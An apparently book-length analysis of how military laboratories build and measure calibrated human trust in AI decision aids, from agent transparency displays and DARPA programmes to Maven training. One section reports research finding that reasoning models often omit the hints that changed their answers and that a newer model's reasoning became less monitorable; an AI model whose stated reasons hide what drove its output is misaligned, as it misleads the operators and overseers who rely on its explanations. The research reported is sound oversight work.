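A widely used military model of transparency comes from the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley also worked. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, designed it for agents, meaning software that pursues goals with some independence, such as a program that plans routes for robots. The model has three levels, adapted from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing or proposes to do, level 2 covers its reasons, and level 3 covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain that prediction is.

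*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes a screen that shows all three. The operator supervises several unmanned vehicles and has to find a man. The agent recommends sending an aircraft called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther.

| Level | Question | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
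| 1 | What is the agent proposing? | Plan A: search with Hawk and Panther |
| 2 | Why? | Hawk is the fastest aircraft and Panther can avoid pedestrians. The screen also shows how much weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. |
| 3 | What does it expect, and how sure is it? | Hawk should arrive first. The length of the search is uncertain, and the agent assumes it will be short. |

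The assumption about the search may be the most useful item on the screen, because it lets an operator who has heard that the man is hiding see that the vehicles might run short of fuel.

Chen and colleagues didn't think an operator always needs all three levels. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected result. They also didn't expect transparency to always increase trust, because an operator who learns from the display that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

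### What happened when people used these displays

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), college students chose between two plans that an agent offered for each mission. In each block of eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Every student used three displays: the plan alone, the plan with reasons, and the plan with reasons and uncertainty.

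Students accepted 87% of the agent's correct recommendations when the screen showed its reasons, about 11 percentage points more than when it showed only the plan. Also showing the agent's uncertainty raised acceptance only to 89%. But the laboratory's own review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), reports that students were best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when the display included all of this information. They took no longer to respond and reported no more workload.

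Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen. People again performed best with the most information, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. That delay may be acceptable when planning a search, but a Patriot crew has less time to respond.

In both experiments, the researchers simulated the agent and controlled what it displayed, so the question of whether its stated reasons were the real ones didn't arise. The students also had information the agent had not taken into account, and a list of its reasons could show them what it had left out.

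Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found that extra explanation can also do harm. Sixty people, mostly in their early twenties, supervised a simulated convoy while they watched for threats and answered messages. An agent called RoboLeader suggested a new route 18 times, and six suggestions were wrong. Participants could catch these errors by reading messages from their command about whether a reported danger was real or had passed.

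The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20. The first saw only the suggestion, the second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the third saw the reason and how many hours old the report was.

| What the agent displayed | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Trust rating (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
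| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

People accepted 19% of wrong suggestions when the screen showed a reason, compared with 54% when it didn't. They became less inclined to accept suggestions in general, but they also got better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The group averages imply that sensitivity, calculated with the signal detection formula given earlier, rose from about 1.4 to 2.2.

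Adding the age of the report cancelled about 70% of the improvement. Wright and colleagues think people found the age ambiguous. A six-hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has gone, or that nobody has checked since. People who saw the age still accepted slightly fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw no reason, so the result only weakly supports the idea that a detailed explanation is worse than none.

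The group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions also gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability. An Army buyer who relied on those ratings would have chosen one of the two less effective displays.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about the route RoboLeader suggested as well as the original one. RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to how often participants accepted wrong suggestions, perhaps because they could now compare the routes themselves. Participants who had scored high on a scale of complacency seemed to do worse when RoboLeader gave its reasons.

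Bhaskara reviewed five studies and found that showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance, but the fullest display was not always the best. A study by Helldin and colleagues, which the laboratory's review summarises, is closer to air defence. People using an automated classifier classified targets more accurately when they could see its uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors, but they were slower and had a higher workload.

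### What a confidence figure leaves out

A confidence figure is shorter than an explanation, but people often misread it. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks small, although it raises the odds of being correct from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. They suggest using ranges or graphics instead of bare numbers, and giving special training to users who have to interpret extreme values.

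They also recommend that military displays show the chance of success rather than failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when thinking about losses. That may suit route planning, but it seems a poor rule for a missile crew. Showing "95% likely to be a missile" makes it easy to forget that one such track in 20 is something else, possibly a friendly aircraft. A display could give both figures.

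Confidence that was accurate in testing can also be badly wrong in use. Suppose engineers tune a classifier on data in which half the tracks are missiles, as in the earlier example of a raid. On the quiet day, only 5 tracks in 1,000 are missiles. A track that the classifier marks as 95% likely to be a missile would then have only about a 9% chance of being one, because evidence that raises even odds to 19 to 1 raises odds of 5 to 995 only to 95 to 995. Software can correct for this if someone tells it what share of tracks to expect to be missiles, but in a war that number is partly a guess.

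### DARPA's two programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, announced its Explainable AI programme in August 2016. Its teams worked on systems that learn from data, which are harder to explain than systems that follow written rules. Some teams built displays that highlighted the parts of an image that most influenced its classification. Others worked on explaining the choices of self-driving vehicles and game-playing agents.

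*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews the program's results. The program's teams typically compared people who saw a system's decisions with people who also saw explanations, and measured their satisfaction, understanding, trust and performance. About 12,700 people took part, most of them online and without supervision.

People preferred AI systems that provided explanations. But the explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. No single kind of explanation suited every user and task.

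DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, which began in 2019, aimed to build a machine that could report to its user how well it was likely to perform in the current conditions. DARPA gave the example of choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can distinguish people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other has 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

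The second car is probably still the better choice. If it was right 99 times out of 100, its true accuracy is likely to be at least 94%. But that holds only if the earlier nights resembled this one, and a machine may not be able to detect important changes in conditions.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, who worked on one of the programme's projects at the University of Colorado Boulder, tested this kind of report in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022). People in an online study could steer a robot through a simulated grid or let it steer itself. When the robot reported its predicted performance beforehand, people's use of it matched its ability more closely and they performed better. The programme's public results seem to be mostly separate papers like this one, so its overall conclusions are hard to determine.

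### Explanations from language models

Both programmes began before large language models were widely used. These models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give people something to check.

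*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) found that people overestimated how often a model was right, and that longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the model's accuracy better when the wording of its explanations reflected its internal confidence. This is the best recent support for displaying confidence, though the participants were answering quiz questions and no enemy was trying to confuse the model.

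The result from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), described earlier, is also discouraging because explanations didn't measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. Language models have improved quickly since the 2025 experiments, but a better model's errors aren't necessarily easier to catch. If a model is wrong less often and its explanations are equally fluent, people have fewer chances to learn what its errors look like.

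### Stated reasons and real causes

A rule-based classifier can show its user the rules it applied. A Patriot display, for example, could list the stored criteria that a track met. Such a list might have shown the crew in the Tornado case how little evidence supported classifying the track as a missile.

A learned model has no such list, because it computes its answer from a huge number of values set during training. When a language model gives a reason, it generates that text in much the same way as the answer, and the reason may have had little to do with how the model reached the answer.

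In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed why the answer changed.

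Both models are now old, but OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the monitorability of its model's reasoning had decreased. Monitorability is how well a person or another program can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Supervisors therefore shouldn't expect newer models to be easier to inspect, though the decrease doesn't mean that the written reasoning is usually false.

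An explanation that misdescribes how a model reached its output can still be useful if it contains facts the crew can check. If a display labels a track as a missile and gives its speed as the reason, the crew can check the speed. If it is within the range of a friendly jet, the speed doesn't justify the label, whatever produced it. The crew learns much less if the speed is correct and fits a missile, because the model may have relied on something else that was wrong.

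### Error patterns or explanations

A crew could instead use test results to learn when the machine tends to be wrong. A major advantage for learned models is that testers can compare the machine's answers with the truth without relying on its stated reasons. Crews can also study the results before a shift, which leaves them less to read during an engagement.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave some of their 225 participants short descriptions of how an AI system behaved on particular kinds of cases, in tasks such as spotting fake reviews and classifying satellite images. The descriptions could improve decisions by helping people notice the AI's failures and encouraging them to rely on it where it was more accurate.

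A similar warning, such as "RoboLeader may not know what command has just told you", might have worked in the convoy experiment. It is short, true and easy to act on. Wright and colleagues didn't test a warning like that, so it is unclear whether it would have helped as much as giving reasons did.

The main argument against relying on error patterns is that tests can miss rare errors. If a machine makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 representative cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to work out what causes it. An explanation is about the case the crew is facing, so it can occasionally expose an error that nobody has seen before.

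Error patterns also describe groups of cases. They can tell the crew which tracks to doubt, but not whether a particular track is friendly.

When a learned model supports a weapon, it is still safer for the crew to rely on tested error patterns than on the model's explanations, because they can't easily tell a correct explanation from one that is only plausible. The display could show each error pattern when it applies. In the earlier example of 100 tracks, 8 of the 20 descending aircraft had the wrong label, so the display could show that figure beside the next descending track, along with the track's route and altitude. Testers would have to check after each software update that the figure was still accurate.

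## How military laboratories measure trust

For more than a decade, American military laboratories have measured how much people trust automated systems, and British researchers have recently joined them. They use questionnaires, eye trackers, heart-rate sensors and records of when a person takes control from a machine or hands it a decision. To show that someone's trust is calibrated, researchers also need to know how reliable the machine was, but the laboratories have published much more about the people than about the machines.

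### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The leading cause of death among F-16 pilots is crashing an undamaged aircraft into the ground, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. This can happen when a pilot passes out in a hard turn, becomes disoriented or concentrates too long on a target. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detects that a crash is imminent, it takes over and pulls the aircraft up.

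Pilots had reasons to be wary of a system that could pull the aircraft up by itself. An older system only told them to pull up, and an airman recalled in Fighter Sweep that its warnings usually came late and were sometimes false. A false pull-up would be more serious than a distracting false warning, because it could take control of the aircraft from the pilot during a low-level attack.

Ho, Skoog and colleagues, including Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), studied the test pilots who had worked on Auto GCAS. The pilots' trust depended partly on whether engineers could eliminate nuisance activations, in which the system pulls up when there is no danger, and partly on how the system flew the escape manoeuvre.

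*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the engineers ranked avoiding nuisances, such as needless pull-ups, above saving the aircraft. This priority makes sense because the base-rate problem with collision alarms in cars applies here too. Suppose one flight in 50,000 would otherwise end in a crash, and the system pulls up needlessly on one flight in 1,000. Pilots would experience about 50 needless pull-ups for every save. Many would want to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

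The number of saves is still small. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither organisation dates its figure, so one count may be more recent. AFRL also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to ground collisions and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 fatalities.

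A documented save gives other pilots a good reason to trust the system. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. Neither could have recovered the aircraft while unconscious, and both would almost certainly have died without the system.

Using saves to raise trust is different from making trust accurate, and the laboratory seems to have wanted both. After the first save, over Syria, Lyons said in a report from Wright-Patterson AFB, the laboratory's home base, that he hoped to "mitigate factors that undermine trust calibration." According to the same report, researchers hoped to see more news of saves as they worked to improve trust in autonomous systems. Pilots who hear only about saves could come to trust the system too much. To judge it accurately, they would also need to hear about its needless pull-ups and the crashes it failed to prevent.

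Researchers also surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots online about Auto GCAS and linked their trust in it to the pilots' characteristics, the situation, and what they had learned about the system. The results can help explain why one pilot trusts the system more than another, but not whose level of trust is warranted.

The gap may not matter much for Auto GCAS. A conscious pilot can usually tell at once whether a pull-up was necessary, and the system acts only in a narrow set of situations. A Patriot crew has neither advantage, so a similar effort to publicise successful intercepts would be a riskier way to build trust.

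### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme is developing software to fly an aircraft in a close-range dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022) attributes the software's 5–0 win over a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course to better aiming and decision-making. But even software that fights well is of little help to pilots if they feel they have to watch it constantly.

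Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried to measure trust during live flights. Nine pilots carried out a mission management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how their gaze moved between the task and the agent, and how hard they were working. They validated these measures against ordinary trust questionnaires.

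Highland and colleagues said they still had to sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. A pilot who rarely checks the agent may have judged it correctly, may trust it too much, or may be too busy to look. Neither the frequency of checks nor a questionnaire can distinguish these cases.

*Automating Flight Control* reports that the Iowa laboratory that worked with DARPA flew a two-seat L-29 jet in which the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. If the pilots under study knew this, some of the trust they showed may have been trust in the safety pilot.

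Another possible measure is hours per disengagement, or how long the software flies before a pilot takes over. Javorsek, who led the operational testing of the F-35, adapted it from miles per disengagement, which developers of self-driving cars use. He argued that the Air Force needed many more flight hours, with pilots supervising, to improve the software and build trust in it.

However, two pilots with the same number of hours per disengagement can differ greatly in how well they judge when to take over. Suppose each monitors 100 dogfights, and the software is about to make a serious mistake in 10 of them. One pilot takes over in nine of those 10 and once when nothing is wrong. The other takes over in one of those 10 and nine times when nothing is wrong. Both have taken over 10 times, but the first has missed one serious mistake and the second has missed nine.

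In real flight, these pilots can be hard to tell apart, because once a pilot takes over, nobody can be sure what the software would have done. In a simulator, researchers could return to the moment of the takeover and let the software continue.

Flight hours also accumulate slowly. Javorsek cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to show it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver, and suggests that combat aircraft would need thousands of flight hours. Even after 3,000 hours without a serious failure, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once every 1,000 hours.

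The programme also flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the AI can control directly. According to MiGFlug's aviation blog post *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, the aircraft made more than 60 test flights between December 2022 and early 2026, including a dogfight against a human pilot and, in 2026, an escape from a simulated missile. Safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI, according to the post.

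If those figures are right, they are encouraging, but software that needs a takeover in about one flight in 20 could still complete 60 flights without needing one. The figures are also mainly evidence about the software. To learn whether the pilots' trust was accurate, researchers would need flights that required a takeover, or simulated flights with planted faults.

### Comparing the pilot with the software

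The programme's work included a Test Pilot School project called Have Fortitude, which DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes as "aimed at developing trust in autonomy." SoarTech, a contractor, planned instead to compare pilots' trust with what the software could do and then adjust that trust to match, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

SoarTech's Glenn Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, set out a test for this that the researchers Okamura and Yamada had published in 2020. It uses three probabilities:

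- *P*(auto) is the chance that the software succeeds at the task.
- *P*(man) is the chance that the person succeeds without it.
- *P*(trust) is the person's own estimate of *P*(auto).

A person overtrusts the software if *P*(trust) > *P*(man) > *P*(auto), and undertrusts it if *P*(trust) < *P*(man) < *P*(auto). Suppose a pilot would win 60% of a certain kind of fight (*P*(man)) and the software would win 50% (*P*(auto)). If the pilot thinks the software would win 70% (*P*(trust)), the pilot overtrusts it and will leave it in control, even though the pilot would win more often.

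The test counts only errors that affect this choice. If the pilot thinks the software would win 95% of fights and it would actually win 80%, the estimate is wrong, but leaving the software in control is still the better choice. This makes the test practical, but it leaves out the software's main benefit, which is freeing the pilot's time. A pilot might sensibly hand a fight to software that is slightly worse at it than they are, in order to coordinate other aircraft.

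Taylor's team planned to estimate *P*(auto) from the software's past performance in similar situations, which would give them a record of reliability that gaze and heart rate can't provide. They also built a virtual-reality display that showed the software's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. That chance proved difficult to compute, and the number is useful only if it is reliable. Taylor noted that calibrating trust sometimes means telling the pilot to trust the system less, which suggests that his team wanted accurate trust.

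### Recent work on combat aircraft

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. During live combat manoeuvres, pilots using it performed their tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The improvement in task performance is the more useful result, because the researchers only simulated the autonomy's control of the aircraft and so couldn't test whether a real autopilot would have deserved the extra trust.

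Researchers have also begun to study trust in uncrewed jets that fly alongside a piloted fighter. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots monitored four simulated aircraft at a time through six scenarios. In four of the scenarios, one aircraft made errors. Because the researchers planted the errors, they could tell whether a pilot had good reason to distrust an aircraft. This was harder to judge in the live L-29 flights.

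Defense News reported that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall expects simulations to be important for boosting pilots' trust in these aircraft. The spacecraft experiments suggest that the accuracy of that trust will probably depend on whether the simulated aircraft sometimes fail.

### In the Moment and the British trials

DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. When several people are badly wounded, for example, experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first. Researchers in the programme study whether a medic will hand such decisions to an AI more readily if its priorities match the medic's own.

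Turek (2024), describing a DARPA programme, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions. The programme would score how closely an algorithm's priorities match those of a trusted person and use the score to establish appropriate trust. DARPA wants AI that people are willing to trust and would not be foolish to trust.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested this with 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers first measured four priorities:

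- how much a person considers whether patients are to blame for what happened
- how much they favour patients from their own unit
- how much they protect their own safety
- whether they search for more casualties or stay with the patients they have.

In one test, participants saw the decisions of three AI systems: one with priorities close to their own, one with very different priorities, and a baseline that the researchers hadn't matched to anyone. The closer an AI's decisions were to a participant's own, the more the participant trusted it, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers matched a single priority and 0.23 when they matched several, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

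The choices were far more one-sided than the ratings. When participants had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they chose the aligned AI 85% of the time. People can rate two systems similarly and still consistently prefer one. But a forced choice doesn't show that a medic would delegate to either system if they could also keep the decision themselves.

British medics took part in similar trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. The medics included members of 16 Medical Regiment, according to ParaData. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes how researchers measured each medic's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Besides blame and affiliation, the trials covered patients' expected quality and length of life.

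The medics then reviewed decisions by what they thought was a lead medic, and said whether they would trust that person enough to delegate. The decisions came from an AI whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the medics' own. The researchers revealed this only afterwards, which kept general opinions about AI from affecting the answers, but the trials therefore can't show how readily the medics would delegate to something they knew was a machine. Dstl's account gives no results.

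Even a strong effect would show only that people trust decision makers who think as they do, not that those decision makers deserve trust. A medic who unfairly favours their own unit may willingly delegate to an AI with the same bias, but their agreement would not make the decisions fair to patients. An AI can also misread a wound even when it shares the medic's priorities.

Researchers would struggle to supply the missing standard when experts disagree about the right answer. But they could add cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as one where the AI overlooks severe bleeding, and test whether medics stop delegating to an aligned AI that makes obvious mistakes.

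This will matter more if the technology advances. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the contractor Kitware, presents higher trust ratings as a success of the first phase and says the second phase aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation," in which no person supervises the decision. Once that supervision is gone, it would be too late to discover that people had trusted the AI because it agreed with them.

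### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

In 2023 the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). As its name suggests, the center aims to make trust accurate rather than simply to increase it.

As part of CaTE, an Army armaments laboratory developed a questionnaire about trust in AI-enabled weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, reports that the laboratory collected measures from more than 80 soldiers who took part in tabletop exercises, mock battles, simulations and engineering events. The full paper gives the number of soldiers as 114.

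The team also filmed soldiers during live exercises to find problems in how they used the equipment. It then built a virtual version of an exercise with the same terrain, controllers and systems. The virtual version may be the most valuable part of the work, because soldiers face each uncertain moment only once in a live exercise. Researchers could repeat that moment virtually, with the AI right for some soldiers and wrong for others, and compare their responses.

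In April 2025 Andrew Mellinger and three co-authors published the centre's guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers both the trustworthiness of the system and the trust of its operators, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). Developers need to measure both under the same conditions, and preferably on the same cases. If engineers test a classifier in clear weather and the Army surveys operators after an exercise in fog, the two results won't show whether the operators' trust was justified.

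### Surveys of serving officers

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of the Army using an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted the technology. The survey randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the AI's precision, how independently it operated and how many civilians died.

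The Modern War Institute reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings. It describes the officers as a convenience sample that doesn't represent the US military. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed as follows.

| Feature | Lower trust | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared with a person: 0.68 |
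| Contribution to the mission | – | High: 0.67 |
| Risk to civilians | Highest: 0.47 | – |

International regulation also raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, almost as much as increasing precision from moderate to maximum did. Trust did not vary significantly with whether the AI was on the ground, in the air or in space, or with which other countries used it.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions. But the survey asked about a technology the Army was using in a war, so it may be a better guide to trust in weapons than to trust in an AI that advises on whether to go to war. He thinks similar attitudes apply at different levels of command, but acknowledges that other researchers may disagree.

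The officers' ratings rose with the AI's precision, as calibrated trust should. However, the officers were given that precision in the survey, while a supervisor often has to infer it from incomplete evidence. An officer who sensibly demands high precision in a survey might still fail to notice when a real system becomes less precise.

The effect of regulation is also ambiguous. An officer may trust a regulated system more because regulators have tested it, which could be a good reason, or because the officer feels safer from blame, which has nothing to do with reliability. Lushenko considers a similar explanation for his weaker finding that officers trusted AI more if they favoured congressional approval.

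He recommends that leaders' AI policies reflect officers' attitudes, which he expects to increase trust. That would be reasonable where officers ask for greater precision and human oversight. It would do less for calibration if leaders changed the rules without improving the systems.

### What each instrument can show

Ficke reviewed how researchers study trust between people and autonomous systems and concluded that no single measure of trust is comprehensive. The main measures need different kinds of additional evidence to show whether trust was deserved.

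| Instrument | What it records | What else researchers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What people say they feel or expect | How reliable the machine was, and what people did |
| Gaze | What people looked at, and for how long | Whether anything was wrong, and whether they noticed |
| Heart rate and similar signals | Physical arousal and effort | Whether distrust, workload or something else caused it |
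| Takeovers | When a person took control | What the machine would otherwise have done |
| Delegation choices | Which decision maker a person preferred | Whether that decision maker made better decisions |

Heart rate is probably the hardest measure to interpret in a fighter, because hard turns and excitement can raise it too, but researchers can record it continuously without interrupting the pilot. Hartzler and Scielzo developed a way for people to report their trust in real time, so that researchers could compare those reports directly with physiological signals. The comparison could show which signals follow reported trust, but not whether that trust was justified.

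Takeovers, in which an operator takes control from the automation, are the most promising measure for a weapon because they record directly whether the operator relies on it. In a Patriot simulator, the equivalent would be stopping a shot or querying a track. Researchers could deliberately mislabel some tracks, so they would know whether each response was right or wrong. When a crew missed a wrong label, gaze records could show whether they had looked at the evidence against it.

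## Training and certifying units that use AI decision aids

Many of the soldiers who now use AI decision aids work in command posts, where software sorts through intelligence and suggests targets. The US Army's best-known aid of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System. An operator can finish the Army's basic Maven course in six hours. The Army's accounts of the course don't mention any test, such as one with planted errors, of whether operators can tell when Maven is wrong.

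### Who uses Maven

Maven takes in video, images and other battlefield data, and its algorithms detect and track possible targets. Staff officers see the results on a shared map and can pass a target to a unit to fire at.

In 2020 the XVIII Airborne Corps, which can deploy worldwide at short notice, received orders to become "the Army's first AI-enabled corps," according to MeriTalk (2024). That year it began an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, in which software searched surveillance data for targets and passed them on digitally. In a later round, Scarlet Dragon 26-1, an artillery brigade practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while receiving targeting data through Maven, the Department of War reports.

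Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that 20 soldiers with Maven can do targeting work that took more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that is even roughly right, far fewer people now have a chance to notice an error, so each needs to be better at noticing them.

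Staff also used Maven in Morocco in May 2026, during African Lion, an exercise with 30 partner nations. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that his operations centre had needed three minutes for one decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike. CBS News doesn't report how the staff had trained, or whether the person who approved the target had any evidence that hadn't come through Maven.

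### What the courses teach

The Army has been writing Maven courses while units are already receiving the software. The leader of the training plan was in a hurry because Maven was reaching units so quickly, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026). In March 2026 his team was planning an eight-hour, hands-on course for operators. The Army's staff college also planned to add Maven to its core curriculum for mid-career officers.

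By June the operator course took six hours, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). The published curriculum looked like this:

| Course | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leader overview | 2 hours | Classified |
| Basic operator | 6 hours | Maps and layers of data |
| Basic builder | 40 hours | Turning a unit's data into applications |
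| Advanced builder (in development) | 10 days | Automating data flows and building applications with AI tools |

The Army also offers operators a manual with 70 tutorial videos and a chatbot that answers questions about procedures. Twelve soldiers from a support unit in Puerto Rico took the operator and builder courses in the first week of June, and the unit's exercise began on 7 June. They had almost no time before the exercise to learn to recognize Maven's mistakes through ordinary use.

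The U.S. Army's *Fort Benning prepares Soldiers to fly, fight with drones* describes a one-week course for small-drone operators that includes 22 hours of live flying. Graduates must then certify on the drones their unit uses. A drone pilot usually sees the result of a mistake at once, while a Maven operator who accepts a wrong target may not, so there is a case for giving Maven operators more supervised practice.

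The builder course has a form of assessment, a capstone project in which students work on a problem from their own unit. Stenson (2026), in *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*, reports that instructors from 11 Army training centres took a pilot version in May. The future advanced course will give graduates an additional skill identifier, a code on a soldier's record. But the project shows that a soldier can make something useful with Maven, which is a different skill from judging Maven's output.

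The most detailed test in circulation is in USAREUR-AF's *Course Syllabus — SL 1* (2026), the syllabus for a one-day Maven course for the Army's headquarters in Europe and Africa. The syllabus is a draft, marked as unofficial, on a non-government website, so the Army may never have used it. The course spends 45 of its 480 minutes on querying the AI, the limits of its output and authorised use. Students must then pass five of six tasks without help, such as filtering a dashboard, finding the battalion with the worst equipment readiness and exporting the page as a PDF. A student who fails the filtering, exporting or classification-marking task fails the whole test.

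According to the draft, "The exercise tests interface use, not trusting the AI output." Testing interface use is a reasonable aim for a first day, but the exercise resembles the Patriot gunnery tables, where a crew could meet every task standard and still be unprepared for a wrong classification.

The XVIII Airborne Corps has also offered more general education. According to Federal News Network, it worked with the US Military Academy on a four-hour introduction to data, and with outside providers on courses worth 90 credit hours for 150 people a quarter. But general knowledge may not be enough. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little AI background changed their answers on an AI's advice more often than people with none.

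The Army also set up a specialist career field, 49B, for AI and machine-learning officers on 31 October 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025). Officers with a few years of service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026, and the Army was considering opening the field to warrant officers (DefenseScoop, 2025). The 49B officers are meant to speed up decisions, sharpen targeting, improve logistics and help to field robots (Army Times, 2025).

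Officers like these could write difficult scenarios for Maven and judge whether a staff is ready, as master gunners do for Patriot. They would need time for this, but a commander with one AI specialist will be tempted to have that person build things instead. Stenson quotes a trainer at Fort Bragg who said commanders were already asking for more than soldiers could provide.

The Army is aware of automation bias. A May episode of its podcast, DVIDS's *Boots-n-Bytes* (2026), is partly about how leaders can build trust in AI tools while avoiding that bias. In Modern War Institute's *The Modern War Journal* (2026), Adam Ropelewski warns that relying too much on algorithms could weaken leaders' initiative, and calls for more training and AI literacy. A test that included wrong recommendations would show whether that training had worked.

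### What the rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and the services to develop training and doctrine for each system. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status and know how to switch functions on and off. The directive also repeats the department's AI principles, including that the relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology. The British Ministry of Defence adopted a similar principle in 2022.

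These rules rely heavily on the word "appropriate". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase about human judgement has lacked a clear definition. Without one, a service that considered six hours of training appropriate and a critic who wanted six months could not prove each other wrong.

The directive may not cover Maven. It excludes systems that aren't weapons, and software that suggests targets to a person is arguably a source of information rather than a weapon. But if the person accepts every suggestion, the distinction makes little difference to anyone at the target.

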